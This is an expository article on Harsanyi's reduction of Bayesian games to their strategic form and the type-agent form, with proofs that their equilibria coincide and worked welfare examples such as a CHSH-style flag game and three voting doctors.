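# Bayes–Nash equilibria as Nash equilibria of the strategic form: Harsanyi's reduction and its consequences for welfare

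## Games in which players do not know each other's payoffs

In many games, players do not know each other's payoffs. A bidder at an auction does not know what the painting is worth to the other bidders, and a firm that sets a price does not know its rival's costs. Game theorists call this a game with incomplete information, or a Bayesian game. In a three-part paper of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi extended John Nash's notion of equilibrium to these games. He showed how to rewrite a Bayesian game as an ordinary one, in which each player picks a complete plan, and proved that the two games have the same equilibria. Theorems about the equilibria of ordinary games therefore also hold for Bayesian games, so the result bears on welfare, meaning how well the players do as a group.

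### Ordinary games and their equilibria

An ordinary game consists of a list of players, a set $A_i$ of actions for each player $i$, and a payoff $u_i(a)$ for each player at every combination $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ of actions. All players choose at the same time. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player likes an outcome, whatever the reason, so a generous player's payoff can rise when someone else gains. A player who faces uncertainty compares expected payoffs, the averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

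A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player gains by switching alone:

$$u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ \ge\ u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative action } b_i,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. Suppose that two people each raise or lower a flag, and that both get 1 if the flags match and 0 if they do not. It is an equilibrium for both to raise, and another for both to lower. Players may also use mixed strategies, which means that they choose at random with fixed probabilities. If each of the two tosses a fair coin, the flags match half of the time, and neither person can improve on that alone, since the other's coin settles the matter. So this too is an equilibrium, worth only 1/2 to each. Even a tiny game without any conflict of interest can have equilibria of very unequal quality.

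### The regress of beliefs

All of this assumes that the players know the payoffs. In the opening part of *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) complained that game theory had confined itself almost completely to that case. Theorists had already studied at length games in which players know the rules but not all the past moves. A poker player, for example, cannot see the other hands but knows the deck, the odds and what each hand wins. A firm that does not know its competitor's costs is missing part of the rules, because those costs help determine the competitor's payoffs.

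Harsanyi reduced all forms of ignorance about a game to ignorance of payoffs. A player who does not know an action's physical outcome, or how much another player values that outcome, does not know a payoff. Doubt about whether an opponent has a certain move can also be treated as doubt about payoffs, because one can model the missing move as available but with a payoff so low that the opponent would never choose it.

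Harsanyi's example is two firms that compete on price. Neither knows the other's costs or financial resources exactly, though each has some information about them, and neither knows how much the other has found out. Firm 1's best price depends on the price it expects from firm 2, and therefore on its belief about firm 2's costs, which Harsanyi called a first-order expectation. But firm 2's price also depends on firm 2's belief about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about that belief, a second-order expectation. Then it needs a belief about what firm 2 believes that firm 1 believes, and so on without end.

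A first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the rival's possible payoff functions, a second-order expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and each higher order adds another layer. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. In a ten-player game, each player holds nine first-order expectations and eighty-one second-order ones. Harsanyi called any model that spelled out the whole series "extremely complicated and cumbersome", and blamed the regress for the theory's slow progress up to then.

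### Types, strategies and Bayes–Nash equilibrium

Harsanyi's remedy was to put everything that a player privately knows when choosing into a single variable, the player's type. A firm's type covers its costs, its resources and whatever it has learned about its rival. Write $t_i$ for the type of player $i$, $T_i$ for the set of types that the player might have, and $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$ for a full combination. One probability distribution $p(t)$, the common prior, covers all combinations, and every player knows it. Each player also knows their own type, and gets beliefs about the others by conditioning on it:

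$$p(t_{-i} \mid t_i) = \frac{p(t_i, t_{-i})}{\sum_{t'_{-i}} p(t_i, t'_{-i})}.$$

Suppose that each of two firms has either low or high costs, and that the common prior assigns probability 0.4 to both being low, 0.4 to both being high, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. A low-cost firm 1 then believes its rival has low costs with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. It also knows that a low-cost rival would assign probability 0.8 to firm 1's having low costs, while a high-cost rival would assign 0.2. Firm 1's second-order expectation is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Every higher-order expectation can be calculated from the same four prior probabilities, so the regress does not have to be written out.

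In general, each type generates an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, as the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Bayesian Games* state. According to Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, this let Harsanyi avoid describing the hierarchy explicitly, an approach that had never produced a workable model. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that using types does not exclude any pattern of beliefs, and *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* extends their result to players who, like many real people, reason only a few steps deep.

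The common prior is a substantive assumption. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 13*, explain that Harsanyi thought differences in what players know should come from an objective mechanism that hands out information, not from different starting beliefs. However, Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, also recognised "inconsistent" games, in which no common prior exists. The prior may make types independent, so that a player's type gives no information about the others' types, or correlated, as with the two firms above.

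A strategy $s_i$ assigns an action $s_i(t_i)$ to each type that player $i$ might have. With two actions and three possible types, a player has $2^3 = 8$ strategies. Osborne and Rubinstein explain why a player who already knows their type still needs a plan for the types they do not have. The other players do not know the player's type, so their choices depend on what they expect the player to do as each possible type, and the player has to consider those choices before acting.

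If all players follow their strategies, player $i$'s expected payoff before anyone learns a type, at what economists call the *ex ante* stage, is

$$U_i(s) = \sum_t p(t)\, u_i\big(s_1(t_1), \dots, s_n(t_n);\, t\big).$$

The payoff $u_i$ now depends on types as well as actions. If no player knows some relevant fact, Harsanyi averages over it beforehand, so $u_i$ is already an expected value. The game is at the *interim* stage when each player knows only their own type, and at the *ex post* stage when everyone knows all the types.

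A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile, that is, one strategy for each player, in which every type of every player does as well as it can, given the others' strategies. In symbols, for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ that can occur and every alternative action $b_i$,

$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i});\, t\big) \ \ge\ \sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(b_i, s_{-i}(t_{-i});\, t\big).$$

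This is an interim condition, since each type weighs its options using its own beliefs. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, proved that the profiles satisfying it are exactly the Nash equilibria of the strategic form, the ordinary game in which players choose whole plans and receive the payoffs $U_i$.

In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, a patient needs treatment 0 or treatment 1, with equal probability. Three doctors examine the patient independently, and each reaches the right conclusion with probability $q$, which is greater than 1/2. The majority of their recommendations decides the treatment, and all three want only that it be correct. A doctor's type is the conclusion the doctor has reached, so each has four plans: report it, report the opposite, always recommend 0, or always recommend 1. Honest reporting by all three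 is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, and with $q = 0.8$ the patient gets the right treatment with probability 0.896. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to recommend treatment 0 whatever they have found. No single doctor can overturn the majority, so none gains by recommending otherwise, and the patient gets the right treatment with probability 1/2.

### The flag example

In a variation on the two flags, each player gets a private signal. Two people sit in separate rooms, and in each room an independent fair coin decides whether the occupant hears "quiet" or "alarm". Each person then raises or lowers a flag without knowing what the other heard. Both get 1 if the flags match and 0 if they differ, unless both heard "alarm", in which case both get 1 if the flags differ and 0 if they match.

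Each person's type is the signal they hear, and the common prior gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of signals. Someone who hears "quiet" knows that matching gives the higher payoff. Someone who hears "alarm" does not know whether to aim for a match or a mismatch, because that depends on what the other person heard, which is equally likely to be either signal. The two have the same interests, so any loss comes from a lack of information or coordination.

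Physicists know this as the CHSH game, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, whose 1969 inequality concerns measurements on pairs of particles. Brunner and Linden (2012) showed in *Bell nonlocality and Bayesian game theory* that such an experiment has the structure of one of Harsanyi's games. The experimenters' questions to each particle correspond to types, and the answers correspond to actions. In Brunner and Linden's version the payoff is 4 for a win and −4 for a loss, which changes only the scale.

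### Four levels of welfare

Welfare is the expected sum of the players' payoffs, $W(s) = \sum_i U_i(s)$. Where all players receive the same payoff, as with the flags, it is simpler to count the shared payoff once. How good an equilibrium is depends on which of four welfare levels we compare it with.

The full-information optimum is the expected welfare if somebody who knew all the types could choose everyone's actions:

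$$\sum_t p(t)\, \max_a \sum_i u_i(a;\, t).$$

The best strategy profile is the one with the highest welfare when each player's action may depend only on their own type, ignoring incentives. Its welfare is $\max_s W(s)$. Because the maximum is outside the sum over type combinations, each player must use one plan for all combinations, whereas a maximum inside the sum would allow different actions for each combination. For example, volunteers may have different free hours, one of the cases Fujii (2025) has in mind in *The power of mediators*. A coordinator who knew everyone's hours could spread the volunteers sensibly over the tasks, but volunteers who know only their own hours will sometimes double up, even if they all follow the best possible rules set in advance.

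The remaining two levels, which take incentives into account, are the welfare of the best and the worst Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Welfare cannot rise from one level to the next, because each level restricts the choice further. The first allows actions that depend on all the players' types, the second only plans in which each player acts on their own type, the third only plans that no type gains by abandoning, and the fourth only the worst of those plans.

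Fujii divides welfare by the full-information optimum, which gives meaningful ratios when payoffs are never negative. The ratio is called the strategy representability gap for the best strategy profile, the price of stability for the best equilibrium, and the price of anarchy for the worst equilibrium. All three lie between 0 and 1, and a higher number means a smaller loss, despite the word "price". (Some authors use the reciprocals.) Every equilibrium is a strategy profile, so the price of stability can never exceed the strategy representability gap, and no equilibrium can recover the welfare lost merely because types are private.

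In the flag example, the full-information optimum is 1, because if both people knew both signals, they could always win by matching in three of the four cases and differing when both signals were "alarm". With private signals, they can agree beforehand that both will always raise their flags. They then win 3/4 of the time, losing only when both hear "alarm".

No pair of plans wins with probability above 3/4. To win whenever at least one of them hears "quiet", the first person's "quiet" action must equal both of the second person's actions, and the first person's "alarm" action must equal the second person's "quiet" action. All four actions are then the same, so the pair loses when both hear "alarm". Every pair of plans therefore fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, get the same figure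 by checking all the deterministic plans. Random choices do not help, even with shared coin tosses, because a randomised strategy is only an average of deterministic ones, as Ambainis (2026) notes in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game*. Entangled quantum particles, which the people in this example do not have, would raise the figure to about 0.85.

The strategy representability gap of the flag example is thus 3/4. For the three doctors it is 1, because even if they had pooled their findings, they could have done no better than follow the majority, which honest voting already does. The two equilibrium levels are harder to work out from the flag rules, because they depend on whether a person who has heard a particular signal, and who expects the other to keep to a plan, would rather do something else with the flag.

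## Harsanyi's construction and the proof that the equilibria coincide

By Harsanyi's theorem, one can find the equilibria of a Bayesian game by writing out its strategic form as a table and looking for equilibria there. Harsanyi reached the table in two steps. He first replaced the original game with one that opens with a lottery over types, which he justified by an assumption about how people use probabilities. He then rewrote the lottery game as a table of plans and proved that this leaves the equilibria unchanged.

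### From missing information to a lottery

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, called the original game $G$ and described it as one particular player sees it. This player takes every fact that affects somebody's payoff and that somebody may not know, and sorts these facts by who knows them. The player averages over facts that nobody knows, such as next year's demand for a product. The list $a_i$ contains the facts about payoffs that player $i$ knows but some others don't, and the list $b_i$ contains whatever the others don't know about player $i$'s beliefs. Together, the two lists are player $i$'s type, $t_i = (a_i, b_i)$.

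The game $G$ consists of the actions, the possible types, the payoff functions and, for each player, a rule $r_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$ that gives each type's beliefs about the other players' types. These beliefs are subjective, and we have not yet assumed any relation between different players' beliefs.

The lottery game, $G^*$, has the same actions, types and payoff functions as the original game, but a single common prior $p$ replaces the separate belief rules. It begins with a lottery that draws a combination of types according to $p$, and each player then learns only their own type. For two firms that compete on price, the lottery consists of four random events, two for each firm. One determines the firm's costs and financial resources, and the other determines how much it learns about its rival. Each firm sees only its own two outcomes.

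The firms in $G^*$ know all the rules, including the lottery and its odds. The only thing they don't know is the result of a chance move, like poker players after the deal. Harsanyi described $G^*$ as a game of "complete but imperfect information", a kind that theorists already knew how to analyze.

For the two games to be equivalent, each type must hold the same beliefs in both:

$$r_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i) = p(t_{-i} \mid t_i) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every type } t_i.$$

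Not every set of beliefs passes this test. Take the two firms with low or high costs again, and keep firm 1's beliefs: whatever its own costs, it thinks the rival four times as likely to have the same costs as to have different ones. But now let firm 2 think, whatever its own costs, that firm 1 is equally likely to have low or high costs. Write $p_{LH}$ for the prior probability that firm 1 has low costs and firm 2 high costs, and so on. Firm 1's beliefs require $p_{LL} = 4p_{LH}$ and $p_{HH} = 4p_{HL}$, while firm 2's require $p_{LL} = p_{HL}$ and $p_{LH} = p_{HH}$. Together these give

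$$p_{LL} = 4p_{LH} = 4p_{HH} = 16p_{HL} = 16p_{LL},$$

so all four probabilities would have to be zero. No common prior fits, and $G^*$ does not exist.

Harsanyi showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* that a common prior, where one exists, is essentially unique. Any two priors that fit the players' beliefs give the same analysis of their choices. They can still give different levels of expected welfare, because expected welfare is an average over the prior. Suppose that two firms always have the same costs as each other, and both know this. A prior under which both almost certainly have low costs fits their beliefs as well as one under which both almost certainly have high costs. The equilibria are the same under both priors, but expected welfare can be very different.

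Even with a common prior, replacing $G$ with $G^*$ rests on a postulate, not a theorem. Harsanyi based it on what he called the Bayesian hypothesis, that people use their subjective probabilities exactly as they would use known, objective ones with the same values. If so, the two games agree in everything that could matter to a player's choice. Someone who thinks that people treat a hunch differently from the odds on a pair of dice has a reason to reject the postulate, but not the algebra that follows.

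The lottery also need not be a real event. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls it a metaphor, since equilibrium analysis only treats the players "as if" they started out equally ignorant and then learned who they are. Harsanyi also suggested a more realistic picture, in which chance draws the players from populations of possible players with different costs, resources and information. An outside observer who knew all of the players' common knowledge but none of their private information would see the situation this way. The draws can be correlated, so a low-cost firm may be more likely to meet another low-cost firm.

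### Plans and averaged payoffs

In $G^*$ a player can choose a plan, which Harsanyi called a "normalized strategy", before the lottery takes place. The strategic form consists of these plans and the expected payoffs $U_i(s)$ (Harsanyi's $W_i$), which are averages over the lottery. The types and the prior no longer appear in it because the averages already account for them.

The strategic form may leave out something relevant. A firm knows its own costs when it sets its price, so it cares about its expected payoff given those costs. The strategic form includes only its average payoff over all the costs it might have had. Perhaps a plan could do well on average by favoring some types at the expense of others, and a type that did badly would want to abandon it.

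Harsanyi saw the difficulty and defined a second version of the game, the "semi-normal form", that keeps each type's own expected payoff. He warned that uncritical use of the averaged version could give counterintuitive results under some solution concepts. Averaging does not change the set of Nash equilibria, though.

### The theorem and its proof

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi proved that every Nash equilibrium of the lottery game yields an equilibrium of the original game, and conversely. For finite games, the theorem is that a strategy profile is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the strategic form.

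Battigalli sets the proof as an exercise, with the hint to maximise separately for each type. Fix the strategies of everyone except player $i$, and let $p_i(t_i)$ be the probability that player $i$ has type $t_i$. If this probability is positive, the type's expected payoff from an action $b$ is

$$v_i(b \mid t_i) = \sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(b, s_{-i}(t_{-i});\, t\big).$$

The probability of a full combination of types is $p(t) = p_i(t_i)\, p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$. Putting this into the definition of $U_i$ and collecting the terms that belong to the same type of player $i$ gives

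$$U_i(s) = \sum_{t_i} p_i(t_i)\, v_i\big(s_i(t_i) \mid t_i\big).$$

So the payoff of a plan is a sum with one term for each type, weighted by that type's probability. The action planned for a type appears only in that type's term.

Suppose first that $s$ is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Then $s_i(t_i)$ maximizes $v_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$ for every type $t_i$ that can occur, so no other plan for player $i$ gives any of these types a higher value. Since the weights are nonnegative, no other plan gives a larger sum either. No player gains by switching plans, so $s$ is a Nash equilibrium of the strategic form.

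Now suppose that $s$ is not a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Then some type $t_i$ of positive probability could gain $d > 0$ by taking an action $b$ instead of $s_i(t_i)$. Let player $i$ switch to a plan that prescribes $b$ for this type and otherwise agrees with $s_i$. In player $i$'s expected payoff, the term for $t_i$ rises by $p_i(t_i)\,d > 0$ and the other terms don't change. So $s$ is not a Nash equilibrium of the strategic form either, which completes the proof.

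As long as the other players' strategies stay fixed, changing one type's action does not affect the payoffs of the player's other types, so the best plan on average is also the best plan for each type. The proof also works for correlated types, because it allows a player's types to have different beliefs. It does not need a common prior, since the sum uses only player $i$'s probabilities, and Battigalli accordingly allows each player a different prior. But if the players' priors differ, there is no single distribution for calculating welfare as an expected sum.

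One of Battigalli's examples illustrates the separate terms numerically. An informed player knows which of two payoff tables applies and chooses $a$ or $b$. An uninformed player, who chooses left or right, knows only that the first table applies with some probability, say 1/4. If the uninformed player goes left, the informed player gets 4 from $a$ and 3 from $b$ under the first table, and 1 from $a$ and 0 from $b$ under the second. The plan "always $a$" is worth 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.75. Switching to $b$ under only the first table lowers this by 0.25, to 1.5, and switching under only the second lowers it by 0.75, to 1. Switching under both lowers it by the sum of these losses, to 0.75. Going left is the uninformed player's best reply to "always $a$", with an expected payoff of 0.75 against 0.25 for going right, so the two plans form an equilibrium.

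The theorem also covers players who choose at random. In the strategic form, a player who randomises draws a whole plan, whereas in the Bayesian game each type can draw its own action. Harsanyi treated these as interchangeable, relying on a 1953 paper by Harold Kuhn. Only one of a player's types occurs in any single play, so payoffs depend only on how often each type takes each action, not on how a plan combines the actions of different types. For example, someone who tosses a coin once to decide between always raising and always lowering a flag does as well, against any strategy of the other person, as someone who waits for the signal and then tosses.

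The theorem does not cover types of probability zero. Their terms in the sum are zero whatever they do, so maximising the sum does not constrain them. In Battigalli's example, if the first table has probability zero instead of 1/4, the plan "$b$ under the first table, $a$ under the second" is as good as "always $a$", and together with left it is a Nash equilibrium of the strategic form. Yet under the first table $b$ is worse than $a$ whatever the other player does. The prior also does not determine what such a type should believe, since conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing zero by zero.

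Harsanyi stated the equivalence with an exception for types that have probability zero, and Battigalli assumes that every type has positive probability. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of computing equilibria, places no condition on zero-probability types and assigns them arbitrary actions at the end. If the definition of Bayes–Nash equilibrium covers only the types that can occur, the equivalence is exact. When types can be any number in an interval, every type may have probability zero, and the equivalence then holds only outside a set of types whose total probability is zero.

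### The table of the flag example

The table gives the full strategic form of the flag example. Each person has two types and two actions, and so four plans. The plan "raise, lower" is to raise the flag after "quiet" and lower it after "alarm". The rows are the first person's plans and the columns are the second person's. Each entry is the probability that the pair wins, which is each person's expected payoff.

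| | raise, raise | raise, lower | lower, raise | lower, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **raise, raise** | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **raise, lower** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| **lower, raise** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| **lower, lower** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

We fill in a cell by counting the wins over the four combinations of signals. Suppose the first person always raises and the second follows "raise, lower". When the second person hears "quiet", the flags match, which wins whatever the first person heard. When the second person hears "alarm", the flags differ, which wins only if the first person also heard "alarm". The total is three wins out of four.

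Every entry is either 3/4 or 1/4. The four types can be placed at the corners of a square so that each side joins a type of the first person to a type of the second and represents one of the four combinations of signals. A walk around the square ends at the flag position where it began, so the flags differ on an even number of sides. On three of the sides the pair wins if the flags match, and on the fourth it wins if they differ, so it wins on an odd number of sides, either one or three.

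The eight cells with 3/4 are all equilibria, because 3/4 is the highest entry in the table. None of the cells with 1/4 is an equilibrium, because every row and every column contains a 3/4, so either person could gain by switching alone. The best equilibrium of the flag example therefore has welfare 3/4, and the price of stability is 3/4, the same as the strategy representability gap. The pair loses a quarter of the full-information optimum because their signals are private, and requiring an equilibrium does not reduce welfare further.

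By the theorem, the same cells must be equilibria when we check each type separately. One such cell is the agreement that both people always raise. Someone who hears "quiet" knows that the other flag is up and that matching wins, so raising wins and lowering loses. Someone who hears "alarm" also knows that the other flag is up, but matching wins only if the other person heard "quiet", which has probability 1/2, so raising and lowering each win half the time. Neither type can gain by breaking the agreement. The average over the two signals is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, as in the table. The indifference after "alarm" also explains why the neighbouring cell, where one person switches to "raise, lower", has the same value.

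The cell in which the first person always raises and the second always lowers fails the test. If the first person hears "quiet", raising certainly loses and lowering would certainly win. This type has probability 1/2 and would gain 1 by lowering, so changing only this action should increase the first person's expected payoff by 1/2. In the last column, moving from "raise, raise" to "lower, raise" does increase it from 1/4 to 3/4.

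The flag example also has an equilibrium in which both people choose at random. If both toss a fair coin whatever they hear, each wins half of the time and neither can do better by changing only their own plan, so this equilibrium has value 1/2.

### Selten's version with one player for each type

The strategic form keeps the original players and gives them more complicated strategies. Reinhard Selten, a German game theorist, suggested to Harsanyi that one could do the reverse, and keep the simple actions but multiply the players. Every type of every player becomes a separate player. If player $i$ has $k_i$ possible types, the new game has

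$$K = \sum_i k_i$$

players, which for two firms with two levels of costs makes four. All $K$ players choose an action. A lottery then selects one type for each original player, with the probabilities of the common prior. The selected players receive the payoffs that their actions bring, and the others receive zero. Harsanyi called this the Selten game, and it is also known as the type-agent form.

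A player who represents type $t_i$ is selected with probability $p_i(t_i)$, so the expected payoff from an action $b$ is $p_i(t_i)\, v_i(b \mid t_i)$, which is that type's term in the sum for $U_i$. Multiplying a payoff by a positive constant does not change which action is best. A profile of actions is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the type-agent form if and only if every type that can occur plays a best response, which is the definition of a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. All three descriptions have the same equilibria.

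Any equilibrium of the type-agent form is also an equilibrium of the strategic form. In the strategic form a player can change the actions of several types at once, while in the type-agent form each type can change only its own. But the player's expected payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each type, so the gain from a joint change is the sum of the gains from the individual changes, and a joint change can be profitable only if at least one of the individual changes is.

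In the type-agent form of the flag example, four people stand at the corners of a square, and each chooses once whether to raise or lower a flag. The lottery picks one of the four sides, and the two people at its ends win or lose together. If everyone raises their flag, three sides win. The person representing the first player's "alarm" type stands between a winning side and the losing one, so lowering the flag would only swap the two. If three sides lose, at least one corner lies between two losing sides, and the person there can make both win by switching. So the arrangements in which nobody gains by switching are those with three winning sides, the same eight as in the table.

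Each version involves some fiction, as Harsanyi acknowledged. If a player chooses a plan before the lottery, then the player must exist, however briefly, without knowing their own costs or tastes. Selten's version avoids this, because everyone can know their own type from the start, but it adds $K - n$ fictitious players to the $n$ real ones. Selten's version also has the advantage that it can be defined even when the players' beliefs do not fit any common prior.

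Total welfare in the type-agent form depends on how payoffs are defined. If everyone who is not selected gets zero, the expected payoffs of a player's types add up to $U_i$, so total welfare is the same as in the original game. When everyone raises a flag, for example, the two "quiet" types expect 1/2 each and the two "alarm" types 1/4 each, for a total of 3/2. This is twice 3/4, since two people share every win. Harsanyi also mentioned a variant in which a selected player's payoff is divided by the probability of selection. This gives each type the payoff $v_i$ that it expects when it knows it is in the game, and does not change the equilibria. But adding up these payoffs would give a type that occurs once in a thousand plays the same weight as one that occurs in almost every play, so a welfare result for the variant need not hold in the original game.

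### Existence, and the size of the table

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, as *Pure Bayesian Nash equilibrium for Bayesian games with multidimensional vector Types* (2023) recalls. If a Bayesian game has finitely many players, actions and types, then each player has finitely many plans, so the strategic form is also a finite game. By Nash's theorem it has a Nash equilibrium, which by Harsanyi's theorem is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the original game. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* credits Harsanyi's concept of types with reducing the existence of Bayes–Nash equilibria to the existence of Nash equilibria. Nash's theorem does not apply directly when there are infinitely many plans.

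Some games have no equilibrium unless players randomise. Suppose two people each have a flag, one wants the flags to match, the other wants them to differ, and neither has private information. Whichever definite actions they choose, one of them would rather switch, so the only equilibrium is for both to toss fair coins. A game without private information is a Bayesian game with one type per player, so some Bayesian games have no equilibrium without randomising.

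The proof that an equilibrium exists gives no practical way to find one, because the strategic form is often enormous. A player with $m$ actions and $k$ types has $m^k$ plans. With 3 actions and 10 types this makes $3^{10}$ = 59,049, and the table for two such players has about 3.5 billion cells. The Bayesian game itself can be described with a 3 × 3 payoff table for each of the 100 combinations of types, or 900 cells in all, plus the 100 probabilities of the prior. The strategic form contains no additional information, because it only lists every way of combining these 900 cells.

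Turning types into players does not by itself remove the problem. In the type-agent form, the two players of the example become 20 players with 3 actions each, and a table with a cell for every combination of their actions would again have $3^{20}$ cells, the same 3.5 billion. The saving comes from the way the payoffs are built up. In a two-player game, each type ever meets only one type of the other player at a time, and never another type of the same player. Its expected payoff is therefore a sum over the possible opponents:

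$$p_1(t_1)\, v_1(b \mid t_1) = \sum_{t_2} p(t_1, t_2)\, u_1\big(b, s_2(t_2);\, t_1, t_2\big).$$

Each term depends on the actions of just two of the 20 players, so this is a polymatrix game. In such a game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of several others, must choose the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. Howson and Rosenthal (1974), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information*, used Selten's idea to show that the equilibria of a two-player Bayesian game are the Nash equilibria of a polymatrix game. Recent methods for polymatrix games could therefore be applied to Bayesian equilibria too.

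*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2014) describes the construction. A game in which one player has $m$ types and the other has $n$ becomes a polymatrix game with $m + n$ players in two groups. Each member of one group plays against each member of the other, as *An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016) also describes. The table for a pair is the original game's payoff table for those two types, weighted by the pair's prior probability as in the sum above, so rare encounters count for little. The example with 10 types on each side has 100 small tables, with the same 900 cells in total as the original description. The flag example has four tables, one for each side of the square.

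The construction also allows correlated types, as *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* points out, because it uses the prior probability of each pair of types directly, and that probability need not be a product of two separate ones.

Random choices also become easier to describe. In the example, a player who randomises over whole plans needs a probability for each of the 59,049 plans, but payoffs depend only on 30 numbers, the probabilities of the three actions for each of the ten types. *Bilinear Games* (2011) puts these 30 numbers in one vector for each player and computes the expected payoffs exactly from the two vectors and a matrix. The same paper finds this transformation already implicit in the work of Howson and Rosenthal, who adapted to Bayesian games the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for finding an equilibrium of a two-player game written as a table.

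With three or more players, a type's payoff generally depends on the types and actions of two or more others at once, so the sum no longer splits into games between pairs. Storing the payoffs separately for each combination of types still avoids the full table. Three players with 3 actions and 10 types each need 1,000 tables of 27 cells, or 27,000 cells in all, while their strategic form has about 206 trillion.

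## Proofs that the best strategy profile is an equilibrium

In the flag example, the best strategy profile is an equilibrium. The same is true of several large classes of Bayesian games, and the proofs use Harsanyi's strategic form.

### Carrying a welfare result over from ordinary games

Suppose every ordinary game in a certain class has an equilibrium with high welfare. We can extend this result to a Bayesian game by showing that its strategic form belongs to the class. The strategic form then has a Nash equilibrium with high welfare, which by Harsanyi's theorem is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the original game with the same welfare.

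The first step can fail. Each payoff in the strategic form is an average over all combinations of types, so averaging must preserve the property that defines the class. Averaging preserves a linear equation or inequality between payoffs that holds for every combination of types, but it may not preserve the property of having an efficient equilibrium. Suppose that a courier must go to a northern or a southern depot without knowing which one is open. The customer knows, but cannot tell the courier. If the northern depot is open, going there earns the courier 3 and the customer nothing. If the southern one is open, going there earns the courier 1 and the customer 9. A trip to a closed depot earns nobody anything. A courier who knew which depot was open would go there, which maximizes welfare. But if the two cases are equally likely, the courier expects 1.5 from going north and 0.5 from going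 south. The courier therefore goes north, and expected welfare is 1.5 instead of the 5 that going south would give.

The method is also limited because the strategic form contains only strategy profiles. It can compare an equilibrium with the best strategy profile, but comparing it with the full-information optimum requires a separate argument, which the next section gives.

### Every finite game has a best equilibrium

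A weak result, that some equilibrium has the highest welfare among all equilibria, holds for every finite Bayesian game. A profile of randomised strategies can be described by the probability with which each type takes each action. The equilibrium conditions require certain expected payoffs to be at least as large as others. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so these inequalities still hold in the limit of any convergent sequence of equilibria, and the limit is also an equilibrium. The set of equilibria is therefore closed. It is also bounded, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and non-empty, by Nash's theorem. Welfare is continuous, so it reaches both a maximum and a minimum on this set, and there is a worst equilibrium as well as a best one.

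But even the best equilibrium may have lower welfare than another strategy profile. Two business partners each decide whether to work on a project. A partner who works adds 4 to its value, and the two share the value equally. Working costs a partner 1 or 3, with equal probability, and only that partner knows which. Since a partner who works gets back 2 of the 4, each will work when the cost is 1 and not when it is 3, whatever the other does. This is the only equilibrium, and its welfare is 3. If both always worked, each would add 4 at an average cost of 2, and welfare would be 4.

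The strong result is that the best strategy profile is an equilibrium. It fails for the partners because each ignores half of what their work produces.

### Teams

The strong result is easiest to prove when all players receive the same payoff. Economists call such a group a team. Jacob Marschak opened the subject with *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), and he and Roy Radner wrote the standard book on it in 1972. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with "common interests and beliefs" who control different decisions and may act on different information. He places team theory between single-person decision theory and game theory.

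Let $U(s)$ be the team's common expected payoff. There are finitely many profiles of plans, so some profile $s^*$ maximises $U$. If a member could gain by switching to another plan while the others kept theirs, the new profile would have a higher $U$ than $s^*$, because all members share the same payoff. This is impossible, so $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium of the strategic form and, by Harsanyi's theorem, a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. As in the flag example, randomising cannot give a higher expected payoff.

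The common beliefs in the definition matter because members who held different priors would average the same payoffs with different weights, and might disagree about which profile was best.

The converse of the strong result is false, since a team can have an equilibrium that is worse than its best profile. The three doctors who always recommend treatment 0 are in such an equilibrium despite their common interests, as are the two people who toss coins to decide about their flags. According to Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, Radner in the 1960s called an equilibrium of a team "person-by-person maximal" and had a separate name for the profile that is best for the team as a whole.

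Equilibria and optimal profiles coincide in one important case. Suppose that team members choose numbers, such as prices or quantities, and that their common payoff is a smooth, concave function of these numbers in every state of the world, so its graph has no separate peaks. Radner proved in 1962 that, under some technical conditions, any profile that no member can improve by a small change in their own plan is then optimal. Every equilibrium in such a team is therefore optimal.

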